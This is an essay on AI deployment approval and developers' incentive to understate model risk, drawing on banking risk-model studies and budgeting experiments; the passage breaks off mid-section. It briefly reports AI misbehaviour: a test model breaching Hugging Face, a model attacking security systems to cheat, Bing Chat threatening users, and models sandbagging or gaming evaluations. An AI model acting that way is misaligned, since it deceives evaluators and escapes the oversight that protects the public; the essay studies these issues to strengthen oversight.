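# Deployment approval and the incentive to understate AI model risk

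## How AI models are approved for release and who knows the risks

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what current AI can do. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a company can release a new model to the public, or in some cases even use it internally, a named body must agree that it is safe enough. This requirement is an approval gate. The body may be part of the company, such as a safety committee or board of directors, or it may be a government regulator. Either way, it relies largely on tests that the developer ran and a risk estimate that the developer wrote. The developer profits from approval and knows more about the model than the approver does, so it has both a motive and an opportunity for understatement, which means reporting a lower risk than its own evidence supports. It can do this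 by misreporting, selecting evidence or choosing not to look for risks.

Companies created most of these approval processes themselves, and recently. Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards, delay or a pause. Nine set conditions for halting a release. Only seven say they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's abilities.

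### One model from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because the company published dated accounts of several of the steps before releasing the model on 3 September 2026.

The approval process begins when the company writes down its risk thresholds, before it has a model to test. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In 2025 it described a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A Critical model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended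 targets when given only a general goal.

Then the company's staff test the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes automated benchmarks and expert-led trials. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra may have achieved this only because it had seen the answers in training, so the staff built a second set from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded far more often on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

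Scores like these depend on both the model and how hard the testers work to bring out its abilities, which is called elicitation. Testers can give the model better tools, let it reason in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), or sample many answers and keep the best one (best-of-N). If they skip such steps, the score is lower, and readers can't tell why from the score alone. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked two basic techniques, chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, though it thought a substantial underestimate unlikely. In the same entry, Anthropic explained that it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, and that it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing this work.

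Someone at the developer then has to judge whether the results amount to "many" systems and "no human help". In early August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further tests, it announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Developers do sometimes report the higher level even when this slows them down, as OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Other thresholds leave more room for interpretation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two conditions for automated AI research, neither of which a single benchmark could settle. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if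 AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Once Astra had crossed its threshold, the case for release depended on safeguards, and OpenAI's staff measured those too. In tests that use tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Another test gave the models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Outside specialists also attacked the safeguards to look for weak points. Based on this evidence, OpenAI judged that it had sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It initially restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

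The approver learns all of this from written reports. At OpenAI, the people with the most power to refuse a release are the furthest from the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that oversees OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. It can recommend approval or ask for more tests or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision. A board committee above the leadership can, according to OpenAI (2025), delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

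### Risk before release

An approval check at public release covers only part of the danger, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) explains. Crash tests suit cars because cars mostly endanger people when driven, but a powerful model is more like a dangerous pathogen, which needs strict security while still in the laboratory. Even before release, thieves can steal the model and employees can misuse it. The model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and could sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines while working inside the company.

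In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model (not Astra) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Requiring approval for public release could not have prevented the breach, because the model had not reached that stage.

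OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. It now monitors its most capable models throughout reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, which requires roughly 20% more computing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also introduced an alignment test that can block the internal use of Astra and similar models. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

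Anthropic also reports on some internal models, but only those it has determined could pose significantly more risk, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already covered. (At a minimum, these include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.) So in most cases the company must estimate a model's risk to find out whether it has to report on that model.

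### Who can refuse a release

Inside companies, an executive usually approves a model's release, and the board has a more distant role. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members, then receive the decision, the assessment and the internal criticism. Their explicit approval is required only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

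As of December 2026, few governments could stop an AI model's release. The European Commission can, because since August the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, but developers do not need its permission beforehand. China's system is closer to licensing. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of public-facing services that could sway opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, and in practice they do so before launch. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure but do not make developers wait for approval. The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, most recently the White House Accord of September 2026.

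Even where the law applies, much of its content comes from the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the Californian, New York and European rules to frameworks developers had written for themselves. The Californian statute, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". An official who enforces it can check whether a company kept to its own threshold, but it is much harder to check from outside whether the threshold was sensible or whether the model really fell below it.

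### Safety cases and risk reports

Approvers receive two main kinds of document. The older is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted it in 1965, and it later spread to aviation, defence and other fields. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how it might work for AI. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator acts on it. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing.

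It has four parts, which are easiest to see in the example that Buhl and colleagues sketch:

- **Objectives** state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million.
- **Arguments** are the chain of claims that, if true, would show that the system meets the objectives.
- **Evidence** supports the claims. It includes test results, reports from outside attackers, expert advice on where to draw the lines, and forecasts of how far users could improve the model after release.
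- **Scope** fixes the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. The sketch allows for a year of improvement in tools and prompting, after which the developer has to write a new case.

The sketch uses an inability argument, which is that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer lists dangerous abilities and offers evidence that the model lacks each one. Buhl and colleagues found the same reasoning implicit in the safety frameworks of the time, and it is quite reasonable for weaker models. It also appeals to developers because they don't have to prove that their safeguards work or that the model is well behaved.

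The drawback is that the case for release then depends entirely on the capability estimate. If the estimate is too low, there is no second argument to fall back on. The developer is also claiming that the model lacks a capability, and the evidence for this consists of failed attempts, which may be due to a weak model or to weak elicitation. As models improve, the claim gets harder to defend even in good faith. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automated AI research, but it conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

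Engineers from older industries also object that AI safety cases mostly argue from tests of the finished model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that a traditional safety case begins with the design and follows the system until its retirement. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the process, and testing is only one step. This matters to an approver because a record of design decisions gives a sceptic something to examine besides the final scores. In September 2026, OpenAI still described full safety cases for training as an aspiration.

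A risk report describes how large the risk is, without having to conclude that a standard has been met. Anthropic adopted the format in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. It publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers the threats considered, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the company believes the benefits justify that risk. A risk report can be good even if its risk estimate is high, whereas a safety case with the same estimate has failed at its purpose. However, the executives who approve the risk report still decide about releases.

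### What the approver cannot see

In both formats the approver depends on private information, meaning facts the developer knows about its model that the approver cannot observe directly. This is an example of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully check. A homeowner who asks a roofer whether the roof needs replacing is in this position. In AI the problem occurs at several levels, since the regulator depends on the company, the board on the executives, and the executives on the people who ran the tests.

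The approver can be in the dark about two different things. One is hidden knowledge, or how dangerous the developer knows the model to be. The other is hidden effort, or how hard the developer looked. A little notation helps to separate them. Let *θ* be the model's true level of dangerous ability and *e* the effort that goes into elicitation. The tests then show

*m* = *θ* − *g*(*e*),

where the shortfall *g*(*e*) is never negative and shrinks as effort grows. The developer reports a level *r*, and the approver compares *r* with the threshold *T*.

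Suppose that *T* is 70 and the true level is 80. A thorough developer might measure 78 and report 65. This is hidden knowledge, and company records contradict the report. A careless or calculating developer might instead test lightly, measure 65 and report that result. An auditor who read all of the second developer's files would find no lie, and would have to examine how the staff ran the tests, or run better ones, to catch the problem.

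A developer can also test a model carefully and still underestimate its risk. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to, so a low score may mislead the developer as well as the approver. The approver sees the same low score whether the developer is mistaken or is understating the risk. Pachocki's explanation of the Hugging Face breach describes an honest underestimate. It may well be accurate, but an outsider who has only the company's account cannot tell whether better testing would have revealed the danger, or whether anyone had a reason not to look.

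## Why an approval threshold rewards a low risk estimate

Understatement, honest error and wishful thinking call for different remedies, so it helps to draw the lines between them before asking when understatement pays.

### What counts as understatement

Every developer has evidence about its model, including test scores, records of how staff ran the tests, and the opinions of the people who worked on it. A competent analyst with no stake in the release could estimate the model's risk from this evidence. A developer understates the risk when it reports a lower estimate than that analyst would and the people responsible for the report know, or have good reason to suspect, that the estimate is lower.

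Misreporting clearly fits this definition, and so does showing the approver only the reassuring evidence. Choosing not to look is harder to classify, because there is never a damning result to hide. But a developer always knows how hard it looked, and so whether its test result *m* could fall well short of the model's true ability. It is understating the risk if it reports *m* as though there were no shortfall, but not if it adds that staff tested for only two days with poor tools and that the true level could be much higher, even though it made little effort to test.

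An underestimate of risk is an honest error if nobody had reason to think the figure was too low. Honest errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and they shouldn't get larger when a delay gets more expensive.

Wishful thinking is harder to separate from deliberate understatement. Staff who want to release a model may interpret ambiguous results favorably and believe what they write. The commercial motive is often the same, but a fine won't deter people who think they are telling the truth. A second opinion might help them. The same person could also shift between wishful thinking and deliberate understatement within a week.

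A company that advertises its devotion to safety may be exaggerating, but that is separate from giving an approver a risk estimate. Finally, the model itself may do badly on a test on purpose, which is a form of what *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation gaming. The model has then deceived the developer, unless the developer suspects what happened and reports the score anyway.

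### When understating pays

The argument that approval gates encourage understatement has four premises:

1. The developer knows more about the model's risk than the approver does.
2. The approver's decision depends on the developer's report.
3. Approval is worth a lot to the developer.
4. If the report is wrong, the cost comes late, rarely or mostly to other people.

The claim about knowledge has some direct support. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI browsing assistant, sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. Such a report would have been useful to other researchers, but publishing it was not in Microsoft's interest.

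In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider may spend less on safety than would be best for the market as a whole, because its fees don't fully pay it for the benefit. The analysis covers smaller failures, such as toxic output or bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. The shortfall in safety spending should be larger for catastrophes, since the damage could exceed everything the provider owns.

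A threshold strengthens the incentive to understate risk for developers just above it, because a small reduction earns them the whole reward. Suppose again that stricter treatment begins at 70. A developer whose honest estimate is 60 gains nothing by reporting 50, and one whose honest estimate is 95 would have to hide 26 points, which somebody would probably notice. But a developer whose honest estimate is 72 can avoid the delay by reporting 69, and two reasonable testers might differ by well over three points. Reports just below the threshold therefore deserve the most suspicion.

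The decision comes down to a simple comparison. Understating pays when

*B* > *qF* + *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the delay that the developer avoids, *q* is the chance that someone detects the understatement, *F* is the penalty if they do, and *L* is the developer's own expected loss from an accident. This assumes that an honest report would bring the delay, that a low report brings approval, that the delay would remove the risk, and that the company cares only about expected money. (Discovery may also cost the company customers, and *F* should include that.)

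In a hypothetical case, delaying a model's release would cost its developer $300 million, while releasing it now carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, so society should prefer the delay. But the company is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. Without any penalty, it gains $250 million by understating the risk and avoiding the delay. For honesty to be the company's better choice, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 billion if the chance of detection is 10%, or $25 billion if it is 1%. Fines in current AI statutes are much smaller. California caps them at $1 million per violation.

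With the same numbers, society should want the delay whenever the chance of the accident is above 3 in 100,000. If the company faces no penalty, it wants the delay only when the chance is above 60 in 100,000, which is twenty times higher. Between those two figures, the company profits from a release that is bad for the world.

The problem arises because the company can't pay the full $10 trillion, and because a rare accident gives the approver few chances to catch a bad estimate. Rarity alone wouldn't cause it, since a company that had to pay the full amount would put its expected loss at $1 billion and accept the delay without any regulator.

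### Do the premises hold?

Developers don't know the true risk either. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so a figure like 1 in 10,000 is mostly judgement. This makes outright lying less likely, but developers can still understate the risk because they know more than the approver. They know how long their staff tested the model, which results were left out and which colleagues objected. And if serious people could defend any estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a company can choose a low one without writing anything false.

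A regulator who knows about the incentive might treat every estimate as too low and add, say, ten points to it. That would correct the average but do little to reduce the incentive to understate risk. An honest developer with an estimate of 65 would face an undeserved delay because the regulator would treat its model as a 75. It would have to understate the risk to get the right result, and a dishonest developer would understate it a bit more.

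Another objection is that some companies gain by exaggerating danger. A frightening model sounds powerful, which attracts customers, investors and press coverage. Warnings may also lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't. OpenAI publicly placed Astra at its highest level of cyber risk two days before releasing it. A cynic could read that announcement as an advertisement, although the several weeks of delay beforehand are evidence against that reading. If the label is worth an amount *P* in publicity and weakened rivals, then understating risk benefits the company only when *B* − *P* > *qF* + *L*. For a company with a lot to gain from publicity about danger and little to lose from a short delay, the left side could be negative, and the approver should then worry about reports that overstate risk.

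A company can also have both motives at once, because they concern different audiences and different quantities. It can tell customers that the model has astonishing abilities and tell the approver that the safeguards make the remaining risk tiny. It can also warn legislators about future models while playing down the risk of the one it wants to release now. Casper and colleagues list tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as earlier cases of industries playing down risks. The precedent is imperfect, though, because those industries didn't use danger as a selling point.

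Reputation and conscience also discourage companies from understating risk. A company that customers catch lying about safety could lose far more than a fine, which raises *F*. Employees who care about the risk may refuse to sign a misleading report or tell someone outside, which raises *q*. Both deterrents are weakest where the evidence is ambiguous, because a company doesn't lose its reputation over a defensible judgement call. Employees also have to weigh their conscience against commercial pressure, which Holden Karnofsky has described from inside Anthropic.

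The premises hold, with exceptions, but we can't tell from the argument alone how often the incentive leads to understated risk. Measuring that requires data from a setting where an interested party estimates its own risk and someone can later check the estimate.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking is the closest such setting. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Riskier assets require more capital, and capital is expensive, so a bank saves money when its assets look safer. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank regulation, large banks may calculate much of that risk with their own models.

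Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, shows how to tell whether a bank's risk model is wrong by accident or was chosen for its low estimate. Accidental errors shouldn't depend on how much the bank would gain from a low estimate, while strategic errors should grow with that gain. Three groups of economists have looked for this pattern.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied trading losses at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Each bank reported its value-at-risk, the daily loss that it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An honest bank with a good model should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter however risky its trades are, because riskier trades should lead it to report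 a higher value-at-risk.

Banks had more exceptions after their capital ran low, which is when reporting low risk helps them most. When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, against an average of 0.54. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own usual record and accounted for shocks that hit every bank at once. They estimate that a bank whose capital had fallen this much reported about 20% less risk than a truthful one. The effect was over four times as large in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed accurate estimates.

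Regulators had anticipated the problem and set a penalty. They count each bank's exceptions over the past year. Four or fewer put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone. During the period of the study, a bank in the green zone had to hold three times its reported value-at-risk (scaled up to ten days), and this multiplier rose to four in the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone also had to prove that its model was sound. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, in force since 2023, sets multipliers from 1.50 to 2.00 and allows supervisors to forbid a bank to use a bad model.

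A rough calculation suggests why this didn't stop the under-reporting. Suppose a bank reports 80% of its true risk. If its daily results followed a bell curve, it would have about eight exceptions a year, where an honest bank would have two or three. The current multiplier for eight exceptions is 1.88, and 0.8 × 1.88 is 1.504, so the bank's capital requirement is almost exactly what an honest bank faces at 1.50. The higher multiplier cancels the saving from then on, but the bank keeps what it saved before the multiplier rose. Any further deterrence has to come from the extra scrutiny and the threat of losing the model. A bank that is desperate for capital this quarter may find it worthwhile to accept a higher requirement next year.

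Begley and colleagues also used the penalty zones for a second test. A bank already headed for the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions than one that expects to stay green, so it has less reason to be careful. Banks just over the line into yellow averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for banks just short of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 24 observations fell in the yellow group and a bank with many recent exceptions may still have the same poor model. However, low capital had a stronger effect on the yellow side of the line, which poor modelling alone wouldn't explain.

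The banks may also have overstated their risk from 2002 to 2006, when they had only 0.09 exceptions per quarter, far fewer than unbiased models should produce. Capital was plentiful then, and fear of the yellow zone may have made them too cautious.

Loans are a better comparison for AI in one respect: defaults are rare and slow to occur, so a bad model can go unnoticed for years. *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) examined loans that several American and foreign banks had made jointly. Each bank estimated the probability that the same borrower would default, so differences between the estimates came from the banks and not the borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. In an earlier draft, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), the estimates of the most optimistic of 15 banks averaged 25%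 below the middle estimate for each loan, and those of the most pessimistic averaged 69% above it.

The pattern held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which makes it less likely that banks with little capital simply like risk and see less of it everywhere. It was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' reported estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they had left out of the reports.

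This comparison shows only that the banks differed in a convenient direction, not which bank was right. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) could check the estimates against actual defaults. Germany let banks start using their own models to set capital for loans in 2007, but supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's estimates therefore determined its capital for some loans but not others. For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower where the estimate determined capital.

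The borrowers in those portfolios actually defaulted slightly more often. If the banks had used real default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more. They also charged higher interest on these loans, so somebody at the banks apparently knew about the risk. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the low estimates, because the approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default.

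Supervisors probably found this bias hard to detect. Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks cut their risk estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The bias was worse in loans issued after the reform, and in portfolios where the rules left more to the bank's discretion. They stress that their findings are not about outright fraud. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, gives examples of this discretion. Banks choose a simulation method, a holding period and how much past data to use, and those with low capital choose less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible, so someone approving an AI model would struggle to prove this kind of understatement.

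Two of these findings differ in a way that should temper confidence in the argument. Behn and colleagues found the most under-reporting for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found the strongest effect of low capital for risky ones, and both took their result as a sign of the incentive. The findings may be compatible, since one is in proportional terms and the other in percentage points, but a theory that can accommodate either pattern gets little support from each. The case rests on the broader result, reached by three different methods, that estimates were lower where low estimates were rewarded.

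### From trading losses to rare catastrophes

The banking evidence supports the argument that an approval threshold encourages AI developers to understate risk, but it is of little use for estimating the size of the effect. AI developers have different staff and motives, and their reward comes all at once when the risk estimate meets the threshold, whereas a bank saves a little capital with every small reduction in its estimate. However, the banks understated risk under much closer supervision than AI developers face. German supervisors required three years of internal use before they approved a model, and banks had to validate it every year afterwards.

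The comparison with trading models is weakest on detecting understated risk, because a trading model makes about 250 forecasts a year that someone can check the next day. Suppose an AI developer reports a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per release when its evidence supports 1 in 10,000. After 100 releases, there is still a 99% chance that no catastrophe has occurred, in which case its record would look the same as an honest developer's.

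Colliard shows that penalties fail in the same way for banks when the dispute is about extreme losses. The regulator learns that a model was too optimistic only when the extreme loss arrives, and by then the bank has failed and cannot pay a penalty. In the inequality, *q* is tiny, and *F* is uncollectable in the one case that would prove the offence. Colliard would prefer the regulator to promise to rescue failing banks that had reported high risk, and to let those that had reported low risk fail. If rescues are not an option, the regulator can require so much capital that every bank could still pay a penalty after a disaster, or it can reward banks for cautious reports.

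Rescue makes little sense for a catastrophe that kills people, and no company could hold enough capital to cover $10 trillion of harm. Rewarding caution is easier to apply to AI, though it would also attract companies that already gain from sounding dangerous.

An approver can still check the more ordinary predictions behind the estimate. Developers forecast which tasks a model can't do and which attacks its safeguards will stop, and users and outside testers often find out within weeks whether those forecasts were right. The Hugging Face breach was what banks call an exception, because the model did something that OpenAI had underestimated. A regulator could count each company's exceptions and check whether they cluster around releases where a delay would have been expensive. But a bank's model has a stated error rate of 1 day in 100, so its regulator knows how many exceptions are too many.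 AI developers would have to attach probabilities to their predictions before release for the count to be as informative.

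## Slack in reports that set the reporter's own obligations

The banks gained from low estimates because each estimate determined how much capital the bank had to hold. Managers inside ordinary companies are often in a similar position. Head office asks a factory manager how much the factory can produce next year, sets a target based on the answer and pays a bonus for beating it. A manager who expects to produce 100 units but reports 80 gets a target that is easier to beat. The 20-unit difference is slack, the room a reporter gains by biasing a report to get an easier target or a lighter obligation.

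Richard Cyert and James March saw some use in slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), since a firm with spare margin can get through a bad year more easily. Accountants now distinguish this cushion from budgetary slack, which managers create by understating what they can produce or overstating what they will spend. Michael Schiff and Arie Lewin argued in 1970 that having managers help set budgets could bring out what they know, but that the slack they build in raises costs and lowers profits.

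### What a developer gains by reporting less danger

A developer seeking approval for a model is trying to influence the obligations that follow from the level of danger it reports, such as safeguards, further testing and delay. If *C*(*r*) is the cost of meeting the obligations at reported level *r*, and *h* is the level an honest developer would report, the slack is *C*(*h*) − *C*(*r*). If approval depends on a single threshold, the slack is either zero or *B*, the whole value of approval.

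A developer's slack differs from a factory manager's in three ways. Head office learns at the end of the year how much the factory produced, but an approver may never learn how dangerous a model was. The developer's slack also puts strangers at risk, whereas the manager's costs the company's owners money. Finally, the slack that Cyert and March defended gives a factory with an easy target something in reserve, but a developer that understates danger uses up its reserve, because its safeguards are then meant for a weaker model than the real one. To keep a useful reserve, the developer would have to estimate the danger as slightly higher than it is.

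An approver also has less to bargain with than head office, which can pay for a candid answer. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a related problem in which the reporter is the AI model itself. A model can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. After the test, the designer decides what the model may do. If more capable models are better aligned, the designer can do as well as if it knew everything about them, because it can safely give more freedom to the models that do well. If more capable models are worse aligned, the test results don't help the designer set permissions, and it should give every model the same ones.

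An approver who controls only permissions faces something like the bad case, though developers aren't models. The more danger a developer admits, the less the approver wants to allow, so the developer gains nothing from candour. The approver has to rely on the developer's honesty or offer something other than permissions.

### How much people lie when it pays

The simplest economic theory predicts that a manager with private information will take all the slack available. Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, tested this on 52 accounting students. Before each three-minute round of decoding numbers into letters, the students set their own budgets. Stevens told them in the instructions that the company would like the budget to match their forecast. Each student earned $1.35 per round plus five cents for every unit above the budget. A student who could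 produce 15 units earned $1.35 with an honest budget and $2.10 with a budget of zero.

By the fifth round, the students set their budgets an average of 41% below what they could produce, much less than the 100% slack that would have paid best. Privacy affected slack, which averaged 60% when the manager saw neither the budget nor the output, 36% when the manager saw both, and 26% when the manager saw only the budget. The gap between 26% and 36% could easily be chance. Every group included some students who took all the slack and some who took as little as possible. In the most private group, more students took all of it as the rounds went on.

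Earlier experiments found less slack. Stevens recounts that in William Waller's 1988 experiment, subjects set budgets at 80% of what they expected to produce, although a budget of zero would have paid best. In Mark Young's 1985 experiment, risk aversion was an important cause of slack. Young also varied whether the superior knew what the subordinate could produce. The superior's knowledge had no significant direct effect on slack, but subordinates whose superiors knew felt more pressure to be truthful, and those who felt more pressure built in less slack.

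In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001) had managers report a cost that only they could see. The managers often gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly. Hobson, Mellon and Stevens (2011), in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, recount that these managers also didn't lie more as the payoff from lying rose. Looking beyond budgets, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined data from 90 experiments and found that people lie surprisingly little, mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

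In most of these budget experiments the subordinate had the final say, whereas a deployment approver can refuse. A 2008 experiment by Rankin, Schwartz and Young, which Douthit and Stevens (2015) followed up in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, tested both arrangements. Some subordinates had to state what a project would cost, while others only proposed how to divide the profit, with the same money at stake. Having to state the cost reduced slack when the superior had to accept the budget, but made no difference when the superior could reject it. Questionnaires suggested that subordinates whose budgets could be rejected saw the exchange as a negotiation instead of a question of ethics.

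That would be bad for approval gates, but the result seems to depend on the setting. Douthit and Stevens repeated the experiment without telling subordinates how much the superior would earn, as is normal in companies. The factual statement then reduced slack strongly, even though the superior could refuse. When subordinates could see the superior's earnings, the effect was weak. An approver could therefore ask a developer to state the level that its evidence supports, instead of accepting a proposal to treat the model as below the threshold. This would take almost no effort and might reduce slack.

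People can also keep a good opinion of themselves while misreporting. Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens (2019), in *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward*, ran an investment game in which managers chose their own pay after privately learning their production costs. Managers returned more money to investors when the report had to show their pay accurately. When they could decide what to label as pay and what as production costs, they labelled some of their pay as costs and returned no more than managers whose reports hid the split. On average the managers didn't consider this dishonest, but the investors did. In a second experiment, managers could avoid mislabelling their pay by choosing the report that hid the split. About 70% chose the itemized report anyway, and a majority of all managers manipulated one.

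AI developers have similar discretion when they decide whether an alarming test result shows a real ability or a fault in the test. They also have far more at stake than the students did, $300 million compared with 75 cents. The banks are a better guide to how professionals behave, and they understated risk by enough to matter. I would not use the laboratory figures to estimate the size of the problem in AI, but they suggest that honesty varies with how a report is worded and who will see it.

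### A bonus for setting an accurate target

In 1971 the Soviet Union began to change how it paid its enterprises, partly to stop managers from pleading for low targets. Weitzman worked out the mathematics in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Planners suggest a target, and the enterprise may choose a higher or lower one. A higher target brings a larger planned bonus, which then grows or shrinks depending on what the enterprise produces.

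Let *ŷ* be the output that the manager reports in advance and *y* the output that follows. Apart from a fixed base, the pay is

*βŷ* + *α*(*y* − *ŷ*) if output beats the report, and

*βŷ* − *γ*(*ŷ* − *y*) if it falls short,

where 0 < *α* < *β* < *γ*. A promised unit earns *β*, an unpromised one earns only *α*, and a promised unit that never arrives costs *γ*.

With *α* = 1, *β* = 2 and *γ* = 3, a manager who knows that output will be 60 has these choices:

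| Report | Pay for the report | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | +20 | 100 |
| 60 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 80 | 160 | −60 | 100 |

The honest report pays best. Economists call such a rule incentive-compatible.

Managers rarely know their output in advance, so consider one who wonders whether to raise the report by one unit. If output turns out to be above the report, the extra unit adds *β* − *α* to the pay. If output falls short, it subtracts *γ* − *β*. Let *p* be the probability that output falls short. Raising the report is worthwhile as long as

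(1 − *p*)(*β* − *α*) > *p*(*γ* − *β*),

and the manager should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens at

*p* = (*β* − *α*)/(*γ* − *α*).

The manager therefore does best to report a particular quantile of their own forecast, meaning a level that output has a known chance of falling below. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, *p* is one half and the manager reports the median. Planners can change the weights to get a more cautious or more ambitious figure, and they know which quantile they are getting. This assumes that the manager cares only about the average bonus; one who dislikes risk will report a lower figure.

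Laboratory experiments give qualified support to truth-inducing pay. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) compared it with pay that rewards slack and found that it reduced slack significantly only when the subordinate knew what they could produce and the superior did not, which is when an approver would need it. In a separate experiment, Waller (1988) found that it reduced slack only among people who were neutral about risk.

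### Scoring a forecast of dangerous ability

Copied directly, the Soviet formula would pay developers more for building more dangerous models. Fortunately, that part is easy to remove. The formula is equal to *βy* minus a penalty for error:

- (*β* − *α*) for each unit by which the report was too low
- (*γ* − *β*) for each unit by which it was too high

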